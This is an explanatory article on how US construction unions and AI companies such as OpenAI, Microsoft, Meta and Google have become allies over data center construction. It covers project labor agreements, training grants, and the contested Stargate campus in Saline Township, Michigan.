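# US building trades unions and technology companies as allies on AI data centers

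## The construction unions and why data center builders need them

US construction unions have become political allies of the technology companies whose AI data centers their members build. Levy (2026) described the alliance in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, published by the Associated Press on May 2. Union members work on many of the biggest projects. Union officers also speak in favor of those projects in town meetings and statehouses, repeating the argument that the country is in a race with China for AI superiority. Levy found the officers blunter than the companies' executives, who rarely address complaints about power, water or noise in public. In Hobart, Indiana, the president of an ironworkers' branch thanked council members considering an Amazon project for "being the adults in the room". In Joliet, Illinois, a resident complained to the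 council that union members had bullied people on their way into the meeting.

Nobody knows exactly how much data center construction is done by union workers. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union told Levy that, according to an internal survey, it has members on more than 90 percent of US data center projects. A spokesperson for the Associated General Contractors of America, a contractors' association, thought the union share of the work was probably about the same as in commercial building generally, roughly a third. Both figures can be right, because a project can have a union pipefitting crew even if most of its other workers are non-union.

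Mark McManus, the pipefitters' general president, rejects as unrealistic the criticism that labor is allying itself with the richest companies in the world. If his union called for a halt, he said, "the data centers would still be getting built." That explains why a union might not bother to oppose data centers, but the way construction workers find their jobs helps explain why unions would campaign for them.

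### Crafts, locals and the hiring hall

Construction workers usually have no long-term employer, unlike factory workers, whose union bargains with a company where they may stay for decades. A union electrician might spend a year working on a hospital for one contractor, then eight months on a data center for another, while staying in the same union.

Each of these unions represents one craft or a group of related crafts. Its local branches, called locals, bargain with the contractors in their area and supply them with workers. Locals of different crafts join together in city and state councils, and the union representatives who appear in statehouses are often officers of these councils. The national federation is North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), led by Sean McGarvey. According to NABTU's *About Us*, it consists of 14 national and international unions and more than 330 state,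 provincial and local councils. Most construction workers are outside these unions. Associated Builders and Contractors' *9 in 10 Construction Workers in 24 States Are Not Union Members* (2026), a release from the trade association of mostly non-union contractors, cites federal figures of 995,000 union members in construction in 2025 and 9 million non-members.

Workers get from one job to the next through a hiring hall, which is mainly a list of people looking for work. At Ironworkers Local 512 (2023), for example, a member who is out of work registers for a region. Journeymen, who have finished their training, come first, then apprentices, then everybody else, including temporary hands and "travelers" from elsewhere. When a contractor asks for ironworkers, the dispatcher reads out the jobs at the hall at 7:30, 8, 9 and 10 a.m., and whoever is in the room gets first pick. After 10, the dispatcher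 phones people in list order. A journeyman who turns down three suitable jobs in 30 days drops to the bottom, and an apprentice can't turn down any. Contractors can change the order by asking for a particular person by name or for someone with a welding certificate.

Federal law does not let a hiring hall favor union members. Non-members may use the hall too, though the union can charge them a reasonable fee, according to *Hiring Halls*, a page from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces private-sector labor law. Members pay dues, which the contractor often deducts from their wages and forwards to the union, according to the construction software firm Procore. So when a local has little work, its members are unhappy and its income soon falls.

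New members mostly join through registered apprenticeships, which combine paid work with classes, meet government standards and end in a recognized credential. Unions and contractors jointly run and fund the programs, and NABTU's *Working with Business & Industry* reports 1,600 training centers in the United States. An electrician's training takes four to five years. *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (Fore, 2026) describes a 22-year-old apprentice in Newport News, Virginia, who started at about $42,000 a year, with classes two nights a week, and expected to earn about $71,000 on finishing. Around Washington, D.C., where data centers are most concentrated, apprentices start at roughly $26 an hour and journeymen earn about $59.50.

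Construction workers are most vulnerable between projects. The Wisconsin Laborers tell members who have lost a job to call the local and get on the out-of-work list, which also satisfies the state's rule that people on unemployment benefits must look for work. In the 2008 recession, Fore notes, nearly one in four construction members of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) had no job. This is why the building trades are largely unmoved by a common objection to data centers, that they need big crews for a couple of years and few people afterwards. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," Jason Shedlock, who heads Maine's building trades council, told Plautz (2026), in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Building a bridge or a school creates temporary jobs too. People on the out-of-work list care whether another project will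 follow, and at the moment data centers keep providing new ones.

### What a project labor agreement does for each side

A data center built by non-union contractors gives no work to the members on a union's list, so unions usually try to secure the work through a project labor agreement. This is a union contract for a single construction project, signed before the contractors hire anyone. US law does not allow such agreements for manufacturing or other non-construction workforces, according to the US Department of Labor's *Six Key Facts About Federally-Funded Project Labor Agreements*. The agreements are not new. The Congressional Research Service's *Project Labor Agreements* (2012) lists the Grand Coulee Dam, the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and Walt Disney World among the projects that used them.

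Under a typical project labor agreement, the project's owner, or a general contractor acting for the owner, first negotiates terms with the unions. The agreement sets wages and benefits, and usually a procedure for disputes that can end in binding arbitration. Every contractor and subcontractor on the site then has to accept it. Non-union firms can bid, but a firm that wins works under the agreement for the length of that project. Contractors typically get their workers from union hiring halls, although some agreements let a non-union firm bring some of its own core employees. In return, the unions promise not to strike, and the contractors promise not to lock workers out.

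The unions gain work for members on their hiring lists, at union pay, on a site where non-union firms can't win contracts by paying less. The benefit to the owner is less certain. For the refurbishment of the Tappan Zee Bridge in New York, one project labor agreement replaced 19 local contracts, each of which would have expired during the project. The consultant who negotiated the agreement put the saving at $6 million, or 4.6 percent. Associated Builders and Contractors, however, concluded that such agreements had raised bids by 26 percent on two New York state projects. Both sources have a stake in the question. The Congressional Research Service judged much of the research inconclusive, partly because large, expensive projects are more likely to use the agreements, which makes it hard to tell what causes the expense. One study it reviewed, for the Department of Veterans Affairs, found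 that the agreements could help in heavily unionized cities but could add 5 to 9 percent to costs in cities with few union workers.

Critics also say the no-strike promise is worth little. *Do Project Labor Agreements Stop Strikes on Construction Jobsites?*, published by The Truth About PLAs, a website that campaigns against the agreements, counts just 45 construction stoppages nationwide from 2015 to 2019. That is a fair point about strikes. But in interviews summarized by the Congressional Research Service, the benefit that some 40 people with experience of these agreements seemed surest of was finishing on time, thanks to a steady flow of qualified labor. For a company in a hurry to open a data center, timely completion is probably the benefit worth paying for.

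Prevailing wage laws set minimum pay for each construction craft in each area, usually on projects with public money. Under the federal version, the Davis-Bacon Act, the Department of Labor surveys contractors and building trades unions to find out what workers earn. If a large enough share of the workers in a job classification earn the same wage, that wage becomes the minimum; otherwise the minimum is a weighted average. Where unions are strong, the minimum is often the union rate, so non-union contractors lose much of their price advantage even without a project labor agreement. Most data centers are private projects, so these laws apply to them mainly where a state makes prevailing wages a condition of a tax break or another benefit.

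### The National Maintenance Agreement

Some owners use existing terms instead of bargaining over a new contract. The National Maintenance Agreement dates from 1971, and contractors have used it mostly at power plants, refineries, steel mills and car factories. It consists of 14 contracts, one for each participating union, that are 99 percent alike, according to *The National Maintenance Agreements*, a booklet from NMAPC, the joint committee of unions and contractors that administers them. A contractor signs up with each craft it needs, at $750 per craft per year. For each new site, it then files a request listing the location, the scope and length of the work, and the number of workers, and the national unions approve or deny it.

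Under the version of NMAPC's *National Maintenance Agreement* (2012) that took effect that year, contractors pay the wages set in the current contract of the local where the work is, and they hire through that local's usual procedure. If the local can't fill a request within 48 hours, excluding weekends and holidays, the contractor may hire from any source. Other clauses suit the owner: contractors owe no travel pay, can schedule four ten-hour days a week at the ordinary rate, and decide crew sizes. Under the strike ban, if a local's own contract runs out and its members walk off other jobs in the area, they keep working at this site unless their employer is taking part in the local negotiations.

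The 2012 text of the national maintenance agreement excludes work "of a new construction nature", but practice seems to be looser. A history from TAUC, the association of union contractors closely tied to the program, mentions power stations built from the ground up. NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) placed a new campus under the agreement, the Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan, for OpenAI and Oracle. Oracle calls the arrangement a project labor agreement "executed under" the national one, which suggests a contract for that site based on the national terms.

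### What has to go up, and who can build it

*Saline Township Data Center Largest Construction Project in Michigan* (Buck, 2026) describes the Michigan campus as three 550,000-square-foot data halls on 250 acres, with a capacity of one gigawatt. The shell is fairly ordinary heavy construction. Operating engineers run the excavators and cranes, laborers and cement masons place the concrete, and ironworkers put up the steel.

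Most of the difficulty in building a data center is getting electricity into the halls and heat out of them. Electricians install the transformers, switchgear and backup generators, then the cabling that carries power to the servers. The IBEW estimates that electrical work makes up 45 to 70 percent of a data center's construction cost. Nearly all the power that servers draw turns into heat, so plumbers and pipefitters build cooling loops, sheet metal workers install ducts, and insulators cover the pipes. In Michigan, OpenAI plans to use a closed loop, which reuses the same water.

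Many data centers also need a new power plant, which requires boilers and pipelines. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania had seen one plant after another shut down, and it recruited no apprentices for four years. By the time of Levy's May report, it was putting together a class of more than 200.

Companies can't find enough of these workers, especially electricians. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the shortage of electrical workers the number one problem slowing the company's data center expansion in the United States. He said Microsoft was using electricians who commute as far as 75 miles or move temporarily for the job. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed some completion dates for OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028, partly because of a labor shortage. Oracle disputed this and said its projects were on schedule. The complaints Fore collected are all about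 electricians, but a data hall also needs working cooling to run, and the pipefitters' union says it has members on nearly every project.

Higher pay draws electricians from other work, but training new ones takes years. Applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places, while about 20,000 union electricians retire each year. Someone who starts today will qualify in 2030 or 2031, and Quartz notes that the hardest phase of data center construction may be winding down by then. Locals also have reason to be cautious about admitting more apprentices, since every one they admit will be on the out-of-work list if the boom ends. An IBEW officer in Baton Rouge raised this concern with Fore, saying that even the biggest project ends and asking how members would make a living afterward.

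Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) finds that the shortage is concentrated in hubs such as Virginia and Texas. A rural township has far fewer tradespeople of its own than the 2,500 working in Saline, and a network of union locals that can bring in travelers, members from other areas, is one of the few ways to assemble such a crew. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and BlackRock have made agreements with the unions or funded their training.

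### The opposition

Besides labor, builders have to deal with local opposition. People who live near proposed data centers worry about higher electricity bills, cooling that drains wells and rivers, noise, exhaust from gas and diesel generators, and the loss of farmland. They resent tax breaks for some of the richest companies in the world. Many also expect AI to take jobs, a fear that Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, found in other parts of the labor movement as well. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*, describes conservative ranchers and farmers on the same side as left-leaning environmental groups. In a national survey cited in Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026), 75 percent of respondents opposed new data centers in their own counties.

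Opponents can act on this through local and state governments. A town or county board can refuse the zoning change a project needs. A local or state government can declare a moratorium, a temporary ban on approving or building new data centers. States can also make data centers pay for their own power supply, or end the sales tax exemption on servers and other equipment, which in Texas is worth more than a billion dollars a year. Labor Notes reported that by early December 2026, five states had suspended approvals and about 700 cities and counties had passed bans or area-wide pauses. These restrictions made McManus's assumption that the data centers would get built regardless harder to defend than it was in May.

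The unions usually favor bargaining. Rob Bair, president of Pennsylvania's building trades council, told Levy in May that communities should work out what they need, such as changes to the plans or millions of dollars for local schools, and ask the companies for it. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, the IBEW urges its members to oppose bans and asks instead for labor agreements, registered apprenticeships and rules that favor contractors with good labor practices. A legislature can attach conditions like these to a permit or a tax break but not to a ban, which partly explains why unions that accept a good deal of regulation fight moratoriums so hard.

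## The national agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and BlackRock

In 2026 NABTU announced national partnerships with OpenAI in March, Microsoft in April, and BlackRock and Meta in August. Google's main contribution has been grants to union training programs. All five companies praise union workers, but none of these announcements obliges a company to hire them. That promise comes, where it comes at all, in separate agreements for single sites. The announced or reported terms, in order of date, are these:

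| Date | Company | Money for training | Union labor on sites | Political cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Google | $10 million at first; $15.75 million by the IBEW's count | No promise | None mentioned |
| March 11, 2026 | OpenAI | $1.5 million over five years | General support for union careers | Joint work on policy and project approvals |
| April 21, 2026 | Microsoft | No sum; free AI courses | No promise | None mentioned |
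| June 11, 2026 | Google | $50 million | No promise | None mentioned |
| August 6, 2026 | BlackRock | No new sum | Project labor agreements "may be appropriate" for some projects | None mentioned |
| August 12, 2026 | Meta | No sum | No promise | None mentioned |

### Google's first grant

In early 2025 Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gave money to the Electrical Training Alliance, which the IBEW runs with the National Electrical Contractors Association. According to Google's *Investing in workforce, energy infrastructure and the policies needed*, the grant would help train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices. The alliance hoped to increase the supply of electrical workers by 70 percent within five years.

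Google's post doesn't give the size of the grant. Electrical Review's *Google bankrolls electrician training in the US to meet AI demand* gives an "initial" figure of $10 million, which Levy also used in May 2026, while the IBEW puts the total at $15.75 million. Google may have added to the grant later. Even the larger amount is only about $121 for each of 130,000 people, so it can have paid for only a small part of the program. The plan included adding AI tools to the alliance's curriculum and giving apprentices access to Google's AI Essentials course.

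Google announced the grant alongside a paper with 15 policy proposals for expanding the electricity supply. The company presented the shortage of electricians and the aging grid as parts of one problem. The unions tend to do the same, since their members build power lines as well as data centers.

### OpenAI's $1.5 million

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and McGarvey announced their partnership on March 11, 2026, the day both attended an infrastructure summit in Washington hosted by the asset manager BlackRock. In the text NABTU (2026) published, the two sides pledge to "help ensure" that AI construction supports union careers and strengthens registered apprenticeships. Their list of subjects for joint work begins with "policy development" and "project entitlement", and also includes training, labor standards and safety.

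Entitlement is a real estate term for the legal permission to build that a project needs from local government, such as a zoning change or site plan approval. Opponents of data centers try to block these permissions. OpenAI and the federation were therefore announcing that they would cooperate on getting projects approved. It is hard to tell how far the cooperation goes, because the wording could cover anything from sharing information about zoning law to filling a hearing room with union members.

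OpenAI did not publicly promise to use union labor on its sites. ENR noted in *Infrastructure Investor BlackRock Makes $100M Pitch to Train More Craft Workers* that the announcement "does not address project labor agreements". The announcement is based on a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do, often without binding them. Neither side appears to have published it. NABTU later described it as "concerning data center construction", so it may contain unpublished hiring terms.

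Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* reported that OpenAI had committed $1.5 million over five years. The money goes to TradesFutures, a nonprofit that NABTU and its industry partners launched in 2023 to prepare people for union apprenticeships. In the March announcement, McGarvey said that unions and their contractors spend $2.5 billion a year on training, so OpenAI's $300,000 a year adds about 0.01 percent.

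NABTU has given different figures for its own total, from "almost $2 billion" in an April release (NABTU, 2026) to more than $3 billion by August. OpenAI's share is between 0.01 and 0.015 percent on any of these figures. It might be fairer to compare the grant with TradesFutures alone, whose programs enroll more than 7,700 people a year. OpenAI is contributing about $39 for each of them.

So the training money is unlikely to be what NABTU wanted most. $0.3 million would pay about two and a half journeyman electricians for a year at the $59.50 an hour they earn around Washington. The Stargate campus in Michigan, the first project under the memorandum, should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople. NABTU's members depend on new projects for work, so a single labor agreement on that scale is worth far more to the federation than the grant.

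The grant, a few hundred thousand dollars a year, won't solve OpenAI's shortage of tradespeople either. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that reaching 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 would take 20 percent more tradespeople than exist today. OpenAI presumably cares more about reaching the workers the unions already train and about the help with approvals, neither of which costs it much.

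ENR reported that, besides money, McGarvey asked at the summit for more notice of coming projects and a place "at the table earlier in the game". A local that learns of a project only when the contractor starts hiring can send the workers already on its list, but it has no time to train more.

On the same day, BlackRock announced $100 million from its foundation to train up to 50,000 workers over five years. The sum is much larger than OpenAI's, but it is open to both union and non-union programs.

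### Microsoft's AI courses

Microsoft and NABTU announced their agreement on April 21, at the federation's legislative conference. The agreement is mostly about teaching construction workers to use AI. According to Microsoft (2026), an earlier stage of the partnership trained 1,500 instructors. The new stage offers free AI literacy courses on LinkedIn Learning, a Microsoft platform, and anyone who finishes one can earn a credential. Microsoft will also write teaching material with instructors from the union training centers and bring AI courses into TradesFutures.

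A course in AI literacy doesn't teach anyone to install switchgear, so the agreement does little directly about the shortage of electricians that Brad Smith has complained about. The announcement includes no funding figure and no commitment about who will build Microsoft's data centers. It mentions in passing a "broader partnership" between Microsoft and NABTU on physical infrastructure but gives no terms.

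McGarvey told Axios in *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* that the unions could offer respected local advocates in return. Having advocates whose families have lived in a community for generations "goes a long way" toward making it comfortable with data centers, he said. Smith seemed less worried about opposition. He told Axios that the campaigns for moratoriums weren't hindering construction, although communities had many more questions than two or three years earlier. He called those questions reasonable.

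### Meta's academy with non-union contractors

On June 8, two months before its agreement with NABTU, Meta announced a training program with Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), whose members compete with union contractors for work. ABC says it was founded on the "merit shop" philosophy, the view that contracts should go to the best bidder whether or not its workers belong to a union.

The program is called America's Workforce Academy. Munis (2026) reported that Meta was committing $115 million to it this year, more than 70 times what OpenAI has promised TradesFutures over five years. Applicants need no experience, and Meta covers their tuition, airfare and lodging and pays them a daily stipend. According to Construction Executive's *Meta, ABC Form Partnership to Launch Academy* (2026), trainees get five weeks of hands-on training at ABC's centers, then a job offer from a contractor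 working on Meta projects. The first locations are in Indiana, Louisiana, Ohio and Texas.

The $115 million also funds training outside ABC's courses. Meta's *America's Workforce Academy* lists a second track, for fiber technicians, which Meta built with the real estate company CBRE. It gives the length of the construction course as four weeks rather than five. The announcements do not break down the funding between the two tracks.

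Five weeks is too short to train an electrician, and ABC itself calls the academy a strategy for "new entrants". But contractors can hire its graduates as helpers almost immediately, while a union apprentice takes years to qualify. The academy also weakens the unions' bargaining position somewhat, because a company that can recruit through ABC has less reason to give NABTU guarantees.

Three days after Meta's announcement, Google took the opposite approach, announcing $50 million from Google.org for skilled trades training in support of 14 unions and four trade and contractor associations (Johnson, 2026, *Growing the next generation of American workers*). TradesFutures gets money to place more participants in registered apprenticeships. The plumbers' and pipefitters' training fund will draw up a five-year expansion plan, and the sheet metal workers' institute will modernize its courses. About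 $20 million goes to the Electrical Training Alliance, which plans to test mobile training centers near big projects.

Google told Levy that most of the labor used to build its data centers is unionized, though neither of its grants commits it to keeping that labor mostly union. But Matt Paules, the IBEW's construction director, said the union works with Google to identify upcoming projects "as far in advance as possible". This early notice, which McGarvey had asked for in March, may well matter more than the grant money, because it gives locals some idea of how many apprentices to take.

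### BlackRock and Meta in August

BlackRock's August 6 agreement with the federation mainly offers the unions early notice of projects. The third party is the AI Infrastructure Partnership, an investment group that aims to raise $30 billion in equity for data centers and the power supply they need. According to BlackRock (2026), the group's expected projects will give the unions "visibility" for planning their workforce. The parties will also "explore opportunities" for more apprenticeships and recruitment, though this commits them to little.

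The BlackRock memorandum is the only one of NABTU's four national agreements whose announcement mentions project labor agreements. The parties acknowledge that such an agreement "may be appropriate for certain projects". BlackRock calls the memorandum "nonbinding" and says it will apply the principles in line with its fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in its clients' interest. The published terms would not stop one of the group's companies from choosing a cheaper non-union bid.

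Meta and NABTU followed on August 12. In its website announcement, Meta mentions "plans to grow their investment" but gives no figure and doesn't promise union contractors any share of the work. The one specific commitment is that America's Workforce Academy "will work with" NABTU's registered apprenticeship programs. So the unions have agreed to cooperate with an academy that Meta set up with their competitors. Meta hasn't explained how this would work, including whether academy graduates would get credit toward a union apprenticeship.

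In the announcement, McGarvey also praises Meta's Future Is For Everyone Fund, a separate program for the communities around its data centers that covers teachers, first responders, and energy and water infrastructure rather than union training. The Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (2026), a column based on an exclusive, put the fund at a billion dollars.

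According to the same column, the deal's "broad outlines" commit Meta to treating construction as a long-term partnership with organized labor, while locals adapt their training to data center work. The column calls the agreement a memorandum of understanding, so these points may come from a document that Meta and NABTU have not released. McGarvey described a more modest arrangement in Fox Business' *Meta taps skilled trades workers to power America's AI infrastructure boom*, saying that lines of communication were open and that the unions could send workers to Meta projects "on an as-needed basis". He added that NABTU's 300,000 apprentices could grow to a million if the demand was there.

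"As needed" lets Meta decide how much union labor it needs. Because it partners with both ABC and NABTU, it can staff one site through ABC's contractors and another through union locals, depending on who has workers available and what they cost. NABTU gains access to a company that might otherwise have relied more on ABC, but it still has to win the work project by project.

### Project Blue and other single sites

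Project Blue, a data center campus near Tucson, Arizona, shows what a union can get at a single site. The sheet metal workers' union, SMART, says the project will be 100 percent union-built under a project labor agreement, a first for Tucson. Such agreements are rare on large private projects in Arizona, a right-to-work state, where workers cannot be required to pay a union as a condition of employment. Schutte (2025) explained in *MOA between County and Beale Infrastructure Ensures Water, Energy, and Economic Commitments* that the labor agreement would be between the unions and the general contractor chosen by the developer, Beale Infrastructure. The agreement would follow NABTU's terms.

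Before construction could start, Beale needed approval from the Pima County Board of Supervisors. The project had faced nearly six months of opposition, mainly over a transfer of county land and its water use in a region with a long drought. The City of Tucson had already declined to annex the site. At a board meeting in December 2025, public comment lasted more than seven hours, and union representatives spoke in support of the project. The supervisors then voted three to two to approve a binding agreement with Beale.

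SMART presents the vote as a union victory. The margin was one vote, so the testimony may have made the difference, but Beale had also made concessions. It had switched from water cooling to air cooling, which uses much less water, and had accepted enforceable conditions on water and energy. Air cooling also requires more sheet metal work. SMART's Local 359 expects the project to employ 50 to 100 sheet metal workers over two years, more than its membership in the Tucson area, so it hopes to recruit non-union workers as well.

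The national partnerships can lead to agreements of this kind, as OpenAI's did in Michigan, but don't guarantee them. In Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI plans to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity from the developer SB Energy. OpenAI (2026) wrote in August that the campus had signed its own memorandum with NABTU "to commit to the project being built", which doesn't specify who will build it. OpenAI says it plans to work with the Ohio building trades council and all of its crafts, and it expects 35,000 construction jobs over six years. If a project labor agreement follows, it would be worth far more to the unions than anything in the March announcement.

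### Are the companies buying a political voice?

Critics say the companies are paying for political influence they lack. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, told Levy that she struggled to win her party's support for a bill regulating data centers because it was competing with a union-backed bill she considered weaker. "The unions don't want to promote anything that would impede data center development," she said. Labor observers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) described the unions' political support as critical to companies in places where data centers are unpopular.

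NABTU doesn't really deny this. Its chief of staff, Mike Monroe, told Bloomberg Law that companies value the unions for the quality of their work, "but also how you're engaging the community matters". He added, "It's helpful to have us in the room." In other words, the unions offer companies political help as well as labor. They disagree with their critics about motive. They say they support data centers because their members need the work, and that they would do so without any grant from a technology company.

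The IBEW's conduct fits that account fairly well. According to WIRED's *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*, the union published its Data Center Principles in March 2026. It wrote them for elected officials and candidates, under the heading "The IBEW is essential to the future of AI". Erica Fein, the union's legislative director, says in IBEW's *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026) that the principles drew more responses from Congress than anything the union had sent before. The union also gave members a toolkit for lobbying Congress against bans.

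The IBEW and the technology companies both oppose bans on data centers. But in its toolkit, the union also asks for labor standards and for data center owners to pay their fair share of energy costs, so that other customers' bills don't rise. These demands would cost the companies money, which suggests that the union isn't merely repeating their message. Joe Zahorik, the IBEW's political director, told members that candidates were now coming to the union, which put it "in a position to steer the message".

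The unions testified for Project Blue in Tucson three months before the first national partnership, which also counts against the idea that the partnerships created the unions' support. The testimony doesn't show that their support was unconditional, though, because they expected to build the project. If the companies are gaining support by offering the unions something in return, it is mainly construction work, and the training grants are small by comparison.

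Some union supporters think the unions are settling for too little. Chief Organizer's *Data Centers and Building Trades* (2026), a post on a labor and community organizer's blog, argues that the building trades should make their threats at the start of a project. According to the post, politicians of both parties sign non-disclosure agreements with technology companies and developers without first securing a project labor agreement or any other firm commitment to union members. The criticism is reasonable when applied to the national agreements, in which the unions offer cooperation first and leave the guarantees for later. NABTU could answer that in Michigan a labor agreement followed within six weeks.

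Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia University, told Plautz that a data center "could be built with good union jobs" and still raise concerns about its effects on the community and the environment. She wants residents and other workers' organizations to take part in the early negotiations too. Cooperation between the companies and the building trades has meanwhile become more formal. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that they joined forces in September in a new group that aims to work with governments on standards and guardrails for data centers.

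## Saline Township, Michigan: a union-built campus the township had rejected

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In September 2025 its elected board voted against a data center that union members are now building there. The campus is part of Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers, and is the first project under OpenAI's memorandum with NABTU. The companies and the unions present it as a national model, but the order of events suggests that a lawsuit did much more than union support to get it built.

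### The refusal and the lawsuit

The developer, Related Digital, had chosen the site months before the township board considered it. Goldman (2026) reports in *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* that Governor Gretchen Whitmer's office contacted OpenAI in February 2025 about bringing a Stargate site to Michigan. That spring, Related Digital worked with the electric utility DTE Energy and Walbridge, a Detroit construction company, to compare four sites in the state. By May it had a deal to buy land in Saline Township from three local owners.

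Related Digital still needed the township to rezone 575 acres from agricultural to industrial use. The planning commission voted five to two against the rezoning on August 12 (The Sun Times News, *Commission votes 5-2 against rezoning 575-acre parcel from agricultural to industrial use*, 2025). About 100 people packed the township hall for the board's September 10 meeting, and most speakers opposed the data center. The treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said that the fire department wasn't prepared for the project and that it conflicted with the township's master plan. The board rejected the rezoning four to one. Several people spoke for the project, but Planet Detroit (2025) mentions no union members among them.

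Kelly Marion, the township clerk, cast the only vote in favor, and she told Goldman she did so because she didn't believe the township could win a fight with Related Digital. Two days after the vote, the company and the landowners sued.

They accused the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land. Saline Township was vulnerable to this claim because it had no industrial land, so it couldn't argue that a data center could be built elsewhere in the township. Its annual budget was about $1 million, and its insurer would pay for a defense only up to a limit. Attorneys warned that Related Digital could add a demand for damages. Even a determined defense might not have kept the data center out, because the developer could have partnered with the University of Michigan, whose building projects don't face local zoning in the same way.

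Within weeks the board voted four to one to settle. According to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*, only the supervisor, Jim Marion, still voted no, so three members had changed sides.

The two sides' consent judgment, a court-enforceable settlement, dates from October 15. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that it included $8 million for fire services, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million for community projects. Related Digital also accepted a 55-decibel noise limit and agreed not to expand the facility or use evaporative cooling, which consumes a lot of water. None of the reported terms concerns labor.

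Before the September vote, the company had offered about $3.2 million. The township eventually got $14 million, more than four times as much. Rob Bair, of Pennsylvania's building trades council, advises communities to ask for what they need instead of flatly refusing. Saline Township refused first and then got a better offer, though $14 million is less than 0.1 percent of the project's expected cost, which was $16 billion by the following spring.

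Because the township settled, no court decided whether its refusal was illegal. David Landry, who represented the township in the case, told Goldman that a municipality "has to have a reason to say no". The board had given reasons, and some residents thought it should have defended them in court. One of those residents, E. Frederick Gall, started a campaign to recall three board members. But Sarah Mills, who studies land use planning at the University of Michigan, said the board had few good options after the developer sued.

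### The hearing on the power contracts

The campus will need up to 1.4 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear plant produces. That would raise DTE's peak load by about 25 percent. In October DTE asked the Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, to approve two contracts for this power quickly, without a contested case, in which the commission has to consider evidence and testimony from various parties. Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, objected. DTE had blacked out parts of the contracts, so outsiders couldn't check its assurance that other customers wouldn't pay more.

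The commission held an online hearing on December 3. About 45 people spoke in two and a half hours, and most participants opposed DTE's request, according to Michigan Public's *Michiganders urge regulators not to rush approval for data center power plan*. Most of the project's few supporters represented unions or business associations. Randall Whitaker, president of the Washtenaw County Skilled Building Trades Council, called the campus a way to invest in the state's workforce and said such projects were "huge for workers".

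Politicians and companies used the promise of union jobs too. Governor Whitmer sent the commission a supportive comment on the day of the hearing. Her office's *Whitmer Submits Public Comment in Support of Stargate Project* (2025) promised more than 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 jobs on the site and 1,500 more across the county. DTE's application also mentioned 2,500 union jobs. Related Digital (2025) had been advertising these jobs since October 30, almost six months before anyone announced a labor agreement.

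DTE had said the project could be canceled if the commission didn't approve the contracts by December 5. WHMI's *Michigan Regulators Blow Past DTE Energy’s Data Center Deadline* (2025) reported that the commission let the date pass. The commission approved the contracts on December 18, with conditions but without a contested case, and the project was not canceled over the delay.

The unions probably deserve little credit for this decision. The commission had received more than 5,000 online comments, and the main dispute was about the risk to other customers, which has little to do with construction jobs. The companies say those customers will benefit. Bank of America (2026), which helped arrange the project's financing, put the savings at $300 million, because the data center will help pay the grid's fixed costs. Walbridge (2026) describes the same sum as an annual benefit, which would be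 worth far more over time.

### Construction without a rezoning

Related Digital had begun moving earth in November, before the commission ruled. Residents couldn't stop the work with a referendum. Michigan law lets them seek a public vote when a township rezones land for industry, but the consent judgment allowed the data center without rezoning, and Saline Township never rezoned the land. In January 2026 the board voted to keep the agricultural zoning, and the developers said they would continue under the settlement, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Data center plan moving forward despite zoning change in Saline Township* (2026).

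Kathryn Haushalter, a former Marine whose husband works in the trades, has a farmhouse across the road from the site. In December she tried to reopen the settlement by asking to join the closed lawsuit as a defendant alongside the township. She argued that the board had approved the settlement without a proper public vote. The meeting minutes seemed to support her, but township officials blamed a clerical error, and a video showed the board voting in open session.

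On February 20, a county judge denied her motion to intervene, partly because she had filed it too late. The judge also considered how difficult it would be to undo a deal already being carried out. Another opponent, Joshua LeBaron, suspected that the developer had hurried to create that difficulty. In WXYZ's *Judge rules against Saline Township resident's motion to intervene* (2026), her lawyer stressed that the hearing concerned only her right to enter the case, not whether the settlement should stand.

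### The labor agreement

McGarvey announced the labor agreement on April 20, 2026, about five months after construction began. Four days later, Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone said they had secured the financing they needed, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center*. By then the project's price had risen to $16 billion, from the $7 billion reported in December.

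The agreement, which general contractor Walbridge helped negotiate, covers all 14 unions in the national maintenance program. The parties don't appear to have published the contract, but the program's standard terms give a fair idea of its contents. They require local wage rates, ban strikes, set overtime at time and a half except on Sundays and holidays, and give every craft the same seven unpaid holidays. Contractors have to guarantee 40 hours' pay to only one foreman per craft on each shift.

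The Boilermakers, who promote the program on their website, say it can cut labor costs by at least 16 percent. If that is right, Related Digital gets the strike ban and pays less for labor than it would under ordinary union contracts. Non-union labor might still cost less, but Related Digital would have to find enough of it.

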